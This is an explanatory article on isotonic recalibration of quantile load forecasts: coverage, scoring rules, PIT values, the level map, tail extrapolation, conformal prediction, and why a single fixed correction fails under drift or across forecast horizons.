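# Isotonic recalibration of quantile forecasts and how it fails when the forecast system drifts

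## Quantile forecasts and what it means for them to be calibrated

A quantile forecast gives a value together with the probability that the outcome will not exceed it. For example, a forecast might give a 95% probability that electricity load, the total demand on a grid at a given moment, will be at most 100 gigawatts (GW) at 5 pm tomorrow. The mathematics is the same for prices, rainfall or sales. Weather services, epidemiologists and grid operators use quantile forecasts because their decisions depend on how bad things might get as well as on what will probably happen. Many models give probabilities that don't match how often the outcomes occur. A common remedy is to fit a correction after training and then keep it unchanged. The correction is often fitted by isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the data. The correction works while new data resemble the data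 it was fitted to, but gets worse when the forecast system changes.

Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*, trained a neural network to forecast load at seven levels, a day or more ahead, for five grids in the United States and Europe. A forecast of that form for a single hour might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Nominal level τ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
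|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast load (GW) | 88 | 89.5 | 92 | 94 | 96.5 | 98.5 | 100 |

The nominal level τ is the forecast's stated probability. The base forecaster is the trained model that produces the uncorrected forecasts.

An operator can use the table to decide how much spare capacity to buy. The median, 94 GW, is roughly what power plants should be ready to supply. The 95% quantile is 6 GW higher, so 6 GW of upward reserve should be enough in 95 hours out of 100. Actual rules follow this logic fairly closely. ERCOT (2025), which runs most of the Texas grid, drafted a 2026 method that bases its fast upward reserve on the 95th percentile of past forecast errors in net load (load minus wind and solar output). It uses errors from the same month of the previous two years. California's operator started buying upward and downward "imbalance reserves" in May 2026, with a separate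 requirement for each hour, according to CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance May Report* (2026).

When the reserve runs out, the operator must find faster corrective measures. A severe shortage can pull down the grid's frequency and force the operator to cut customers off, as Costilla-Enriquez, Weng and Ortega-Vazquez explain in *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift* (2026). So the stated 95% has to be accurate. If the quantile really covers only 90% of hours, an operator who trusts it runs short in 876 hours a year instead of 438. Texas had a similar problem in 2026, when processing errors made ERCOT's probabilistic model use too low a level of net-load uncertainty. As a result, ERCOT bought less of two reserve products than the approved method appears to have required, according to its *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services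 Methodology* (2026).

### Quantiles, intervals and coverage

Behind the seven numbers lies a predictive distribution function F, where F(y) is the forecast probability that the outcome Y will be at most y. The quantile at level τ turns the question round:

q(τ) = the smallest y for which F(y) ≥ τ

In the table, F(100) = 0.95, so q(0.95) = 100 GW. Two quantiles bound a prediction interval. The interval [q(0.05), q(0.95)] runs from 88 to 100 GW. Its nominal level is 90% because the forecast puts 5% of the probability below it and 5% above.

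Coverage is what happens in practice:

coverage(τ) = (number of outcomes at or below their forecast q(τ)) / (number of forecasts)

If 920 of 1,000 outcomes fall at or below their 95% quantiles, coverage is 92% and the coverage gap (coverage minus nominal level) is −3 percentage points. For intervals, coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside. Gaps can be much larger in practice. In *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026), the 90% intervals from LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, covered 82.4%, 73.9% and 63.4% of outcomes on three forecasting tasks.

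Interval coverage can also look right while both ends are wrong. Suppose 2% of outcomes fall below the 5% quantile and 92% fall below the 95% quantile. The interval then covers 90% of outcomes, as it should, but load exceeds the upper end in 8% of hours instead of 5%, and those are the hours that threaten supply. For this reason, Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, require a calibrated central interval to miss equally often on each side.

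### Pinball loss and the continuous ranked probability score

Coverage is a property of many forecasts together. To train a model or compare two of them, one also needs a score for each forecast, and for a single quantile that score is the pinball loss:

loss = τ · (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ) · (q − y) if y < q

With τ = 0.95 and a forecast of q = 100 GW, the pinball loss is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 for an outcome of 103 GW and 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 for an outcome of 97 GW. A forecast that is too low therefore has 19 times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount, which favours a high forecast. Raising q slightly increases the loss by 1 − τ per GW when the outcome is below q and reduces it by τ per GW when the outcome is above. These changes balance on average when the probability of an outcome below q is τ, so the true quantile minimises the expected loss.

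The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole distribution at once:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here 1{x ≥ y} is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, so the score measures the squared distance between the forecast distribution and a forecast that puts all its probability on the outcome. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same unit as the outcome. If F is uniform between 90 and 110 GW, an outcome of 100 GW scores 1.67 GW and an outcome of 110 GW scores 6.67 GW. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

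CRPS equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels between 0 and 1, and *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) uses this relation to approximate CRPS from a handful of quantiles. The approximation can be rough. For the uniform forecast and an outcome of 100 GW, doubling the average loss over the seven levels in the table gives 1.43 GW instead of 1.67, partly because those levels are unevenly spaced. A second weakness matters more to a grid operator. Pinball loss shrinks to zero as the level approaches 0 or 1, so the extreme quantiles have little effect on CRPS. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) warns against judging tail forecasts by CRPS for this reason. Someone who buys reserve based on the 95% quantile should look at the loss at 0.95.

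The usual measure for intervals is the Winkler score, or interval score. It equals the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside the interval, a penalty of 2/α times the size of the miss, where 1 − α is the nominal level. A 90% interval from 88 to 100 GW scores 12 if load is 97 GW and 12 + 20 × 3 = 72 if load is 103 GW.

### PIT values and the reliability diagram

Probability integral transform (PIT) values let us check coverage at all levels together instead of one at a time. The PIT value of an outcome is the forecast's cumulative probability at that outcome, Z = F(Y). If load turns out to be 97 GW, the table puts the PIT value between 0.75 and 0.90, and linear interpolation gives about 0.79.

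Pooled calibration means that coverage equals the nominal level on average over all forecasts. When it holds at every level, the PIT values are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1:

P(Z ≤ τ) = P(F(Y) ≤ τ) = P(Y ≤ q(τ)) = τ for every τ

Only the uniform distribution has P(Z ≤ τ) = τ for every τ, so Z is uniform.

The middle step needs F to be continuous and strictly increasing, and the last step is pooled calibration. The argument also works in reverse, so uniform PIT values imply correct coverage at every level. For distributions with jumps, *Regression diagnostics meets forecast evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2023) spreads each PIT value at random over the jump, which restores the result. With only seven quantiles, interpolation is not strictly necessary. The quantiles divide the range into eight slots, and calibration at the seven levels requires the slots to hold 5%, 5%, 15%, 25%, 25%,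 15%, 5% and 5% of outcomes.

A reliability diagram plots observed coverage against nominal level, which is equivalent to plotting the cumulative distribution of the PIT values. A perfectly calibrated forecast lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the forecast quantile is too low, because too few outcomes fall beneath it, and a point above means it is too high. When intervals are too narrow, the curve is above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high levels. When the whole forecast is biased low, the curve is below the diagonal throughout. Isotonic recalibration uses this curve, constrained never to decrease, to map nominal levels to observed coverage.

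Before correction, 4.3% of outcomes fell below the 5% quantile of Debnath and Mia's network, and 93.8% fell below its 95% quantile. Both figures are under their nominal levels, which looks like a forecast slightly too low at both ends. Debnath and Mia describe this as overconfidence in the tails, but only the 95% quantile's figure fits that description.

Gaps this small may be due to chance. With 1,000 independent outcomes, the standard error of coverage at the 95% level is about 0.7 percentage points. Load errors are not independent, since a heatwave that the weather forecast missed will spoil all 24 hours of a day. Treating the 4,344 hours in half a year as independent gives a standard error of 0.3 points, but if each of the 181 days really counts as one observation, it is 1.6 points. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*,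 draw 90% bands on their reliability diagrams to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecast would stray by chance. On load data, bands that assume independence will be too narrow.

### Pooled and conditional calibration

Suppose a 90% interval covers 98% of mild days and 82% of extreme days, and that the two kinds of day are equally common. Pooled coverage is (98 + 82) / 2 = 90%, so the interval passes a check of pooled coverage. But 18 of every 20 misses fall on extreme days, when spare capacity is hardest to find. On mild days the operator pays for reserve it will almost never use.

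Conditional calibration requires coverage to equal the nominal level within each group of forecasts. Forecasts can be grouped by the weather forecast, the hour of the day, the horizon (how far ahead the forecast looks), or their own value. In that last case, among all hours with a 95% quantile near 100 GW, load should stay at or below that quantile 95% of the time. Pooled error cannot exceed the average error within groups of a fixed size, because gaps of opposite sign cancel in the pool. In the example, the pooled gap is zero and the average absolute gap is 8 points. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a study of large pretrained forecasting models, proves an ordering of this kind for groups defined by horizon and by predicted quantile value. It also finds that the error conditional on the predicted quantile was larger than the pooled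 error for every pairing of model and dataset.

Dheur and Ben Taieb point out that finite data cannot ensure calibration in every conceivable group without strong assumptions about the distribution. Finer groups contain fewer outcomes, and someone has to choose which groups matter.

A fair test of conditional calibration groups forecasts by information available when they were issued, such as a predicted price or temperature. A group of hours picked for their high outcomes will contain most of the upward misses even if the forecaster is perfect. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026), a study of British day-ahead prices, 90% intervals from a neural network covered 51.2% of the 123 hours with prices above £150 per megawatt-hour and 11.5% of the 52 hours above £200. The intervals gave little protection in those hours, but these figures alone cannot show how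 much of the shortfall a better forecaster could have avoided.

### Why calibration needs sharpness

A forecaster could ignore the weather, the hour and the season, and always issue the distribution of all past hourly loads. If next year resembles the past, about 95% of outcomes will fall below its 95% quantile and its reliability diagram will follow the diagonal. The forecast is still useless, because it gives the same interval for 3 am in April as for a July afternoon, perhaps 60 GW wide where a competent forecast would need 12 GW.

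Gneiting and Resin give a version with exact numbers. Let μ be a standard normal variable, and let the outcome be normal with mean μ and variance 1. A forecaster who sees μ issues N(μ, 1), while one who does not can issue N(0, 2), the overall distribution of outcomes. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated over all cases pooled together. The informed forecaster has a 90% interval 3.29 wide and an expected CRPS of 0.56, compared with 4.65 and 0.80 for the other forecaster.

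Sharpness is the narrowness of forecast intervals. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) measures it by the average variance of the forecast distributions. Forecasters still follow the rule from *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007), which is to make the forecast as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can make an interval narrow. On the data center loads, LightGBM's intervals at the 24-hour horizon were about half as wide as those of a competing neural network, 5.4 against 10.9 kilowatts, but their coverage was far below the nominal level. The network's coverage stayed between 87.6% and 88.5% on the three tasks.

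Conditioning on the forecast's own value also fails to reveal the historical forecaster's weakness, because its forecast never changes and so there is only one group. Grouping by season or hour reveals it immediately.

### Training, calibration and test periods

A fair test of any correction needs three periods of data in time order. The base forecaster learns from the first, the training period. The correction learns from the second, the calibration set, which the forecaster has not seen, because a model's errors on data it has already fitted are usually too small. The third, the test period, is only for measurement. Debnath and Mia trained on 2015 to 2020, fitted their correction on January to June 2021, checked it on the rest of that year, and tested on 2022 and 2023. They therefore fitted the correction without data from July or August, when load in Texas peaks.

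Dheur and Ben Taieb split their 57 datasets at random, which is reasonable for tables of unrelated cases. With load data, a random split would put hours from the same heatwave in all three sets, and the test would overstate how well the correction works.

The standard guarantees for a correction assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration data and the future data together would not change their joint distribution. Drift is change over time in the system or the forecaster that alters the distribution of forecast errors. In Texas, for example, the average net-load error and the size of the extremes shifted from year to year between 2022 and 2025. Under drift, a fixed correction can lose its coverage.

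## How the isotonic calibration stage works

The calibration stage does not change the base forecaster. It measures how often outcomes in the calibration set fell below the forecast quantile at each stated level, then corrects every later forecast by the same rule. Kuleshov and colleagues published the usual method, which they adapted from Platt scaling. Platt scaling turns a classifier's raw scores into probabilities by fitting a smooth S-shaped curve.

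### The level map

The recipe has three steps:

1. For each forecast in the calibration set, compute the PIT value of the outcome, Zᵢ = Fᵢ(yᵢ).
2. Estimate the distribution function of these values, G(p) = P(Z ≤ p). The raw estimate is the share of calibration PIT values at or below p, and isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve to it.
3. Replace each new forecast distribution F by G∘F, which gives the value y a cumulative probability of G(F(y)).

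The level map G gives the coverage G(p) at each level p, so it is the curve in the reliability diagram. If only 90% of calibration outcomes fell at or below their 95% quantiles, then G(0.95) = 0.90. For a forecast whose 95% quantile is 100 GW, recalibration lowers the cumulative probability at 100 GW from 0.95 to 0.90.

The proof that this produces pooled calibration takes three lines. For any level τ,

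P(G(F(Y)) ≤ τ) = P(F(Y) ≤ G⁻¹(τ))

= G(G⁻¹(τ))

= τ

The first line holds because G is increasing, the second because G is defined as the distribution function of F(Y), and the third because G and its inverse cancel. The corrected PIT values are therefore uniform, which is the same as pooled calibration. Dheur and Ben Taieb present the argument this way.

The cancelling step requires G to be continuous. This holds for grid load but not for some other outcomes, such as solar output at night, which is always zero. Every quantile of a perfect night-time forecast is then also zero, and the outcome falls at or below all of them. Coverage is therefore 100% at every level, and relabelling the levels cannot lower it. The proof also assumes that new forecasts miss in the same way as those in the calibration set, which is no longer true after drift. It covers only the pool of all forecasts, so errors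 that differ by horizon or by predicted value can remain after the correction.

When these conditions roughly hold, the method works well. Kuleshov and colleagues tried it on eight public datasets of 194 to 8,192 cases each. Calibration error, the sum of squared coverage gaps over a set of levels, fell on all eight for a neural network and on six for Bayesian linear regression. They also trained a recurrent network to forecast daily sales of one grocery item in four stores, using data up to May 2016, and tested it on the rest of that year. The network's 90% intervals missed most of the outcomes before the correction and contained about 90% of them afterwards. In a simulation, ordering stock based on the corrected forecasts earned $61,690, against $60,894 and $60,082 with two other methods of estimating a network's uncertainty. They give no figure for the uncorrected forecasts, so it is unclear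 how much of that profit came from the correction.

### From the map to the corrected quantile

A grid operator wants a number of gigawatts at a given level. The corrected quantile at level τ is the value y that solves G(F(y)) = τ. Applying G⁻¹ to both sides gives F(y) = G⁻¹(τ), and so

corrected q(τ) = F⁻¹(G⁻¹(τ))

To produce the recalibrated τ-quantile, the calibration stage finds the stated level that has covered a share τ of outcomes, then reads the base forecast at that level.

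Suppose the seven levels of the forecast in the previous section had the coverage shown in the second row below. The forecaster is overconfident at both ends. Linear interpolation gives the values between levels.

| Nominal level τ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage G(τ) | 9% | 15% | 29% | 50% | 70% | 84% | 90% |
| Old quantile (GW) | 88 | 89.5 | 92 | 94 | 96.5 | 98.5 | 100 |
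| Level to read, G⁻¹(τ) | below 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.207 | 0.50 | 0.804 | 0.95 | above 0.95 |
| New quantile (GW) | below 88 | 88.3 | 91.3 | 94 | 97.2 | 100 | above 100 |

90% of outcomes fell at or below the old 0.95 quantile, so it becomes the new 0.90 quantile. The median does not change. The 80% interval, which runs from the 0.10 to the 0.90 quantile, contained 69% of outcomes before the correction and widens from 9 GW to almost 12 GW.

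The map is easy to apply in the wrong direction. Kuleshov and colleagues describe a case in which only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the 95% quantile, and they write that "we adjust the 95% quantile to 80%". The correct reading is to keep the value in gigawatts and change its label from 95% to 80%. A programmer could misread the phrase as replacing the 95% quantile with the 80% quantile, which would wrongly compute F⁻¹(G(τ)).

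With the numbers in the table, the mistaken rule replaces the 0.95 quantile with the old 0.90 quantile, 98.5 GW. This lowers the coverage of the 0.95 quantile from 90% to 84% and cuts the upward reserve above the median from 6 GW to 4.5 GW, when the reserve should have grown. Coverage of the 90% interval falls from 81% to about 70%.

The code will not flag the error, because G and G⁻¹ are both increasing functions from [0, 1] to itself. Two easy checks can catch it. After correction, an overconfident forecast should be wider, and coverage on the calibration set should be almost exactly nominal.

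A forecaster can avoid inverting the map by stopping at the relabelling, as *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* does in its experiments. In the example, the operator would receive the same seven values with the labels 0.09, 0.15, 0.29, 0.50, 0.70, 0.84 and 0.90. These labels are calibrated, and G does not have to be continuous, but the list no longer contains a 95% quantile.

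### Quantiles beyond the grid

The operator most needs the corrected 95% quantile, but the table shows only that it is above 100 GW. Its value can't be determined more precisely because the calibration set has no coverage estimates for levels above 0.95, and the base forecaster produces no quantiles at those levels.

Debnath and Mia had the same problem. Their network's 95% quantile covered 93.8% of outcomes before correction, so the corrected quantile had to come from a level above 0.95, the top of the network's grid. They report 95.1% coverage after correction, but in describing the calibration stage they do not explain how they extended the map past its last level.

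How the map continues makes a large difference. A fitted isotonic curve stays flat beyond its last point. In the example it would never rise above 0.90, so the software would find no level that covers 95% and would probably fall back on the old top quantile, with its 90% coverage. A straight line from the last point to the corner (1, 1) gives G⁻¹(0.95) = 0.975. Platt scaling, carried over to quantiles, fits a curve with two parameters:

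G(τ) = σ(a · logit(τ) + b)

Here logit(τ) = ln(τ / (1 − τ)) and σ is its inverse. With a = 0.77 and b = −0.05, this curve comes within 1.3 points of all seven coverages in the table, and it gives G⁻¹(0.95) = 0.98.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* measured how these choices affect calibration error. The experiment used four pretrained forecasting models on 42 dataset configurations and fitted each map on the earliest 20% of the forecast windows. One version of each map used thirteen levels from 0.01 to 0.99, while another used only the deciles, 0.1 to 0.9, and then had to supply levels for the tails. The error is the average distance, in percentage points, between a quantile's new label and its coverage on later data.

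| Level | No correction | Isotonic, fitted on 13 levels | Isotonic, fitted on deciles | Platt, fitted on deciles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.05 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.95 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 10.6 | 2.7 |

The isotonic map fitted on deciles doubled the error at the 99% level because it gave the 99% quantile the same label as the 90% quantile. It still reduced the error at the 5% and 95% levels. Averaged over the four tail levels, its error was slightly higher than with no correction, while Platt scaling more than halved the error. Between the 10% and 90% levels, the methods were almost equal, with errors of 4.7 to 4.9 points.

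Platt scaling does well here because coverage in these tails happened to follow the same curve as at the middle levels. A calibration set of deciles can't be used to check whether this will hold for another forecaster. When the map was fitted at all thirteen levels, isotonic regression was the most accurate method at every one of them, so it is better to fit the map at the levels the operator will use. If the forecaster is overconfident, the base model also has to produce quantiles further out than those levels. In the example, also training the model on the 0.98 or 0.99 quantile would have supplied the missing value.

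### What isotonic regression adds

Isotonic regression takes a sequence of numbers y₁, …, yₙ and finds the non-decreasing sequence closest to it. It chooses θ₁ ≤ θ₂ ≤ … ≤ θₙ to minimise

Σ (yᵢ − θᵢ)²

The standard way to compute the isotonic fit is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It goes through the sequence from left to right and starts a new block for each number. Whenever a block's average is lower than that of the block before it, the algorithm merges the two and gives the merged block the average of all its members. It then compares the merged block with the one before it, and continues merging backwards until the block averages no longer decrease from left to right.

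In the sequence 0.10, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, the first two points are in order. The third is lower than the second, so the algorithm pools them into a block with average 0.35. The fourth, 0.20, is lower than 0.35, so it joins the block, whose average becomes (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.30. That is above 0.10, so the algorithm stops. The result is 0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, and the sum of squared changes is 0.02.

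When the data are for a classifier, the outcomes are zeros and ones. A rain forecaster's data, for example, pair each stated probability with a 1 if it rained and a 0 if it didn't. When sorted by stated probability, these outcomes are almost never in increasing order, so the algorithm averages long stretches of them. The sequence 1, 0, 0 becomes 1/3, 1/3, 1/3. In *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) derive the exact maximum number of distinct values that can remain after pooling, which is 89 for 1,000 outcomes. They use this limit to prove that isotonic calibration of a classifier becomes accurate as the data grow, whatever the distribution of the data.

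In the calibration stage for quantiles, the isotonic regression returns its input unchanged. The recipe passes it the share of PIT values at or below each calibration outcome's PIT value. For four outcomes with PIT values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95, these shares are 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. The share of values at or below p cannot fall as p rises, so the shares are always in order and the algorithm has no blocks to merge.

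Utpala and Rai (2020) pointed out in *Quantile Regularization* that the fitted curve passes exactly through every point. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves the matching result for forecasts that consist of a few quantiles. An outcome that falls below the 75% quantile also falls below the 90% quantile of the same forecast, so coverage cannot fall as the level rises. The isotonic map therefore equals the observed coverage at each level. In the example, coverage is 9, 15, 29, 50, 70, 84 and 90%, which isotonic regression would leave unchanged. Histogram binning, which counts PIT values in equal-width bins, gives the same map wherever its bin edges match the forecast levels. In the study's experiments, the two methods never differed by more than 0.0001 on any error measure.

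The isotonic calibration stage is an empirical distribution function with a rule for filling the gaps between points. Dheur and Ben Taieb compute it that way, without running a regression. The filling rule has little effect on coverage but matters more for probability densities, because the density is the slope of the corrected curve and jumps at every calibration point. In their experiments, joining the points with straight lines made the density score clearly worse, and smoothing the curve with a kernel avoided most of that decline.

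Because the regression does no averaging, any noise or bias in the calibration data carries over into the map. Utpala and Rai compared calibration error with and without the isotonic stage on ten datasets. The stage increased the error on five datasets when the base model was a network with dropout, and on seven when it was an ensemble of five networks. On the largest datasets, it removed nearly all of the error. They attribute the failures to overfitting on small samples.

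Sample size can't be the whole explanation. One of Utpala and Rai's failures was on a dataset of 8,192 cases, where the ensemble's error rose from 1.2% to 19.1% on their measure. With several thousand points, the sampling error of an empirical distribution function is well under one percentage point. Utpala and Rai describe Kuleshov and colleagues' recipe as fitting the map on the same data that trained the base model. If their experiments did the same, reusing the training data is a likelier cause. Errors on training data are usually too small, so the PIT values cluster near the middle and the fitted map wrongly narrows the intervals. Kuleshov and colleagues saw no serious overfitting in their tests, but they too advise using a separate calibration set. When data are scarce, they suggest splitting them into K parts, holding out each part in turn to fit a map, and averaging the K resulting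 forecasts.

### The link to conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn the past errors of any model into prediction sets with guaranteed coverage. The guarantee comes from counting ranks. Suppose the calibration set contains n PIT values with no ties, and one new outcome arrives. If the old and new data are exchangeable, the new PIT value is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the joint ranking. The probability that it is at or below the k-th smallest calibration value is therefore k / (n + 1). Choosing k = ⌈(n + 1)τ⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, gives

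coverage = ⌈(n + 1)τ⌉ / (n + 1)

The coverage is never below τ and exceeds it by less than 1 / (n + 1). For the 95% level and 1,000 calibration outcomes, k is 951 and the coverage is 951 / 1,001, or 95.005%. This result holds regardless of the base forecaster's quality, though a poor forecaster gets wider intervals.

Dheur and Ben Taieb prove that the calibration stage becomes distributional conformal prediction, a conformal method, if the level map divides its counts by n + 1 instead of n. For a 95% target and 1,000 outcomes, the ordinary map picks the 950th value, which gives coverage of 950 / 1,001, or 94.9%. The difference is negligible with that much data, but with 50 outcomes the ordinary map covers 94.1% and the conformal one 96.1%. Maps that join the points with lines or smooth them also pick slightly different positions and lose the exact coverage guarantee.

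If k is larger than n, no value in the calibration set is high enough and the corrected quantile is infinite. The 95% level needs at least 19 calibration outcomes, and the 99% level needs at least 99. An infinite bound is useless to a grid operator, but it correctly indicates that there are too few data to support the level.

Dheur and Ben Taieb think this guarantee may explain why corrections fitted after training did so well in their experiments. On their 57 datasets, each with 15% of the cases reserved for calibration, these corrections gave significantly better pooled calibration than adding a calibration penalty during training. But the penalties often gave a better CRPS, so Dheur and Ben Taieb recommend them to users who care about more than coverage.

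Conformalized quantile regression, another conformal method, avoids the problem of the missing tail of the grid by working in the units of the outcome. For the 95% quantile, it computes the error y − q(0.95) for every calibration forecast, takes the ⌈(n + 1) × 0.95⌉-th smallest error, and adds it to each new 95% quantile. If that error is 1.2 GW, the example's 95% quantile moves from 100 to 101.2 GW, and the base forecaster doesn't need to produce a 0.98 quantile. However, every hour gets the same 1.2 GW, whereas a level map widens an uncertain forecast by more than a confident one. Among Dheur and Ben Taieb's models, a network that outputs quantiles directly had better calibration and CRPS with this correction than with either of the training penalties they tested on it.

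### Sampling error

The conformal formula gives the average coverage over all possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. With 1,000 independent outcomes, the true coverage of the corrected 95% quantile varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. A static calibrator keeps its initial error, so if the true coverage is 94.3%, load will exceed the quantile in about 500 hours every year instead of 438, even if nothing in the system changes.

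The error shrinks slowly, from 2.2 points with 100 outcomes to 0.2 with 10,000, and halving it takes four times the data. Because load errors are correlated, the error from half a year of hourly data can still be as large as 1.6 points. The error is also larger relative to the target miss rate at extreme levels. Of 1,000 outcomes, only about ten lie above the 99% quantile, and the standard deviation there is 0.3 points, almost a third of the operator's 1% target miss rate.

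So the correction can do harm when the forecaster was already nearly calibrated. It replaces the forecaster's own gap with a random one, which is typically half a point or more with 1,000 outcomes. Debnath and Mia's results may be an example. Their 90% interval covered 89.9% of outcomes without the calibration stage and 90.4% with it. Coverage at the two ends of the interval did improve, to 5.0% and 95.1%, but the original gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

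Recalibration clearly helps when the gaps are larger. The forecaster in the worked example has gaps of 4 to 6 points at six of its seven levels, and recalibrating on a few hundred independent outcomes would be enough to remove most of that miscalibration.

### Repairing quantiles that cross

Debnath and Mia's model uses isotonic regression in two very different ways. A network that predicts seven quantiles side by side can produce them out of order, for example 98.6 GW at the 0.90 level and 98.2 GW at the 0.95 level. This is called a crossing, and it makes no sense as a probability forecast because it implies that load is more likely to stay below the lower number than below the higher one. To repair it, the model runs isotonic regression across the seven values of each forecast. In the example, pooling sets both quantiles to 98.4 GW.

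Crossing repair works on the gigawatt values of one forecast at a time and needs no outcomes, while the calibration stage adjusts probability levels using a whole calibration set of outcomes. A forecast's quantiles can therefore be in order but badly calibrated, as in the table above, and crossing repair would leave them unchanged.

Crossed quantiles have to be repaired before the level map is applied. The proof that coverage rises with the level relies on each forecast's quantiles being in order, and when they cross, an outcome can fall below the 0.90 quantile and still lie above the 0.95 quantile. The level map keeps ordered quantiles in order because G⁻¹ never decreases, so a higher level always gives an equal or higher value. Methods that shift each quantile separately can put them out of order, so the quantiles may need repairing again afterward. Conformalized quantile regression, for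 example, adds a different number of gigawatts at each level, and some procedures that update forecasts after every outcome also move each level separately.

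## What one correction for all forecasts can and cannot fix

A level map relabels every forecast in the same way, so it can remove errors that all forecasts share. Suppose load is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 GW around a mean μ that the forecaster knows, but the forecaster always states a standard deviation of 0.7 GW. The 90% interval is then 2.30 GW wide and covers 75% of outcomes. The level map G(p) = Φ(0.7 · Φ⁻¹(p)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, turns every forecast into the true distribution, N(μ, 1). The interval widens to 3.29 GW and covers 90% of outcomes whatever the value of μ. The expected CRPS falls from 0.58 to 0.56 GW.

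Errors that differ between forecasts are harder to fix. In a simulation by Allen and colleagues, μ varies as a standard normal variable, and one forecaster states the correct spread but puts the centre one standard deviation too high or too low at random. This forecaster's 90% interval covers about 74% of outcomes. A level map restores 90% coverage by making every interval 4.57 GW wide, barely narrower than the 4.65 GW needed by a forecaster who knows nothing about μ and always issues the distribution of all past outcomes. Recalibration gives perfect pooled calibration and improves the expected CRPS from 0.84 to 0.81, which is still slightly worse than the second forecaster's 0.80.

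### Gains when calibration and test data are alike

Random splits make the test data resemble the calibration data, which is the most favourable setting for a fixed correction. Kuleshov and colleagues (2018) used random splits on eight public datasets, holding out 25% of each for testing and repeating this five times. They fitted the level map on the same data that trained the model. Calibration error averaged over the eight datasets fell from 0.125 to 0.030 for a neural network and from 0.077 to 0.036 for Bayesian linear regression. Two rival methods that change the network itself had average errors of 0.146 (concrete dropout) and 0.126 (an ensemble of five networks). On a larger task, estimating the depth of each pixel in a photograph, recalibration cut the error from 0.055 to 0.024.

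Dheur and Ben Taieb also split their 57 datasets at random, but they kept the calibration data separate. Corrections fitted after training gave the best pooled calibration but often made CRPS somewhat worse.

The effect on sharpness varied. The conformal correction made forecasts less sharp for a network that outputs quantiles. Recalibrated networks that output a mixture of normal distributions were sharper than some of those trained with a calibration penalty. Fitting the correction on the training data, which left 80% of each dataset for training instead of 65%, gave significantly sharper forecasts and slightly better CRPS but worse coverage.

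The correction is often meant to reduce sharpness. As Kuleshov and colleagues point out, a forecaster whose intervals were too tight, like the one in the previous section's worked example, has to widen them. The widening does harm only when some forecasts didn't need it, as in Allen and colleagues' simulation.

### Why one map cannot calibrate every horizon

Load forecasts usually cover many horizons, and coverage can be too high at some and too low at others. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* measures this with two errors. The pooled error is the distance between the nominal level and the coverage averaged over all horizons. The horizon-averaged error is the average distance between the nominal level and the coverage at each horizon. The horizon gap is the horizon-averaged error minus the pooled error, so it measures how much error cancels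 out when horizons are pooled.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves three results about what a single map can do. First, some map removes the pooled error completely. Pooled coverage rises from 0% at level 0 to 100% at level 1, so if it rises without jumps, it equals τ at some level. The map, which is G⁻¹ from the previous section, uses the forecast quantile at that level.

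Second, no map can bring the horizon-averaged error below half of the original horizon gap. The study gives a two-horizon example that reaches this limit. At the median, the first horizon might cover 60% of outcomes and the second 40%. The next table shows the effect of taking the corrected median from other quantile levels of the base forecast.

| Level read for the median | Coverage, horizon 1 | Coverage, horizon 2 | Pooled error (points) | Horizon-averaged error (points) |
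|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 48% | 32% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.50 (no correction) | 60% | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 62.5% | 16.25 | 16.25 |

Without correction, the horizon gap is 10 points, so the floor is 5. Reading the forecast at level 0.60 reaches the floor but raises the pooled error from 0 to 5 points. This is a best case because coverage at the first horizon happens to stay flat between levels 0.50 and 0.60. Normally, raising the level would also push coverage at the first horizon further above 50%.

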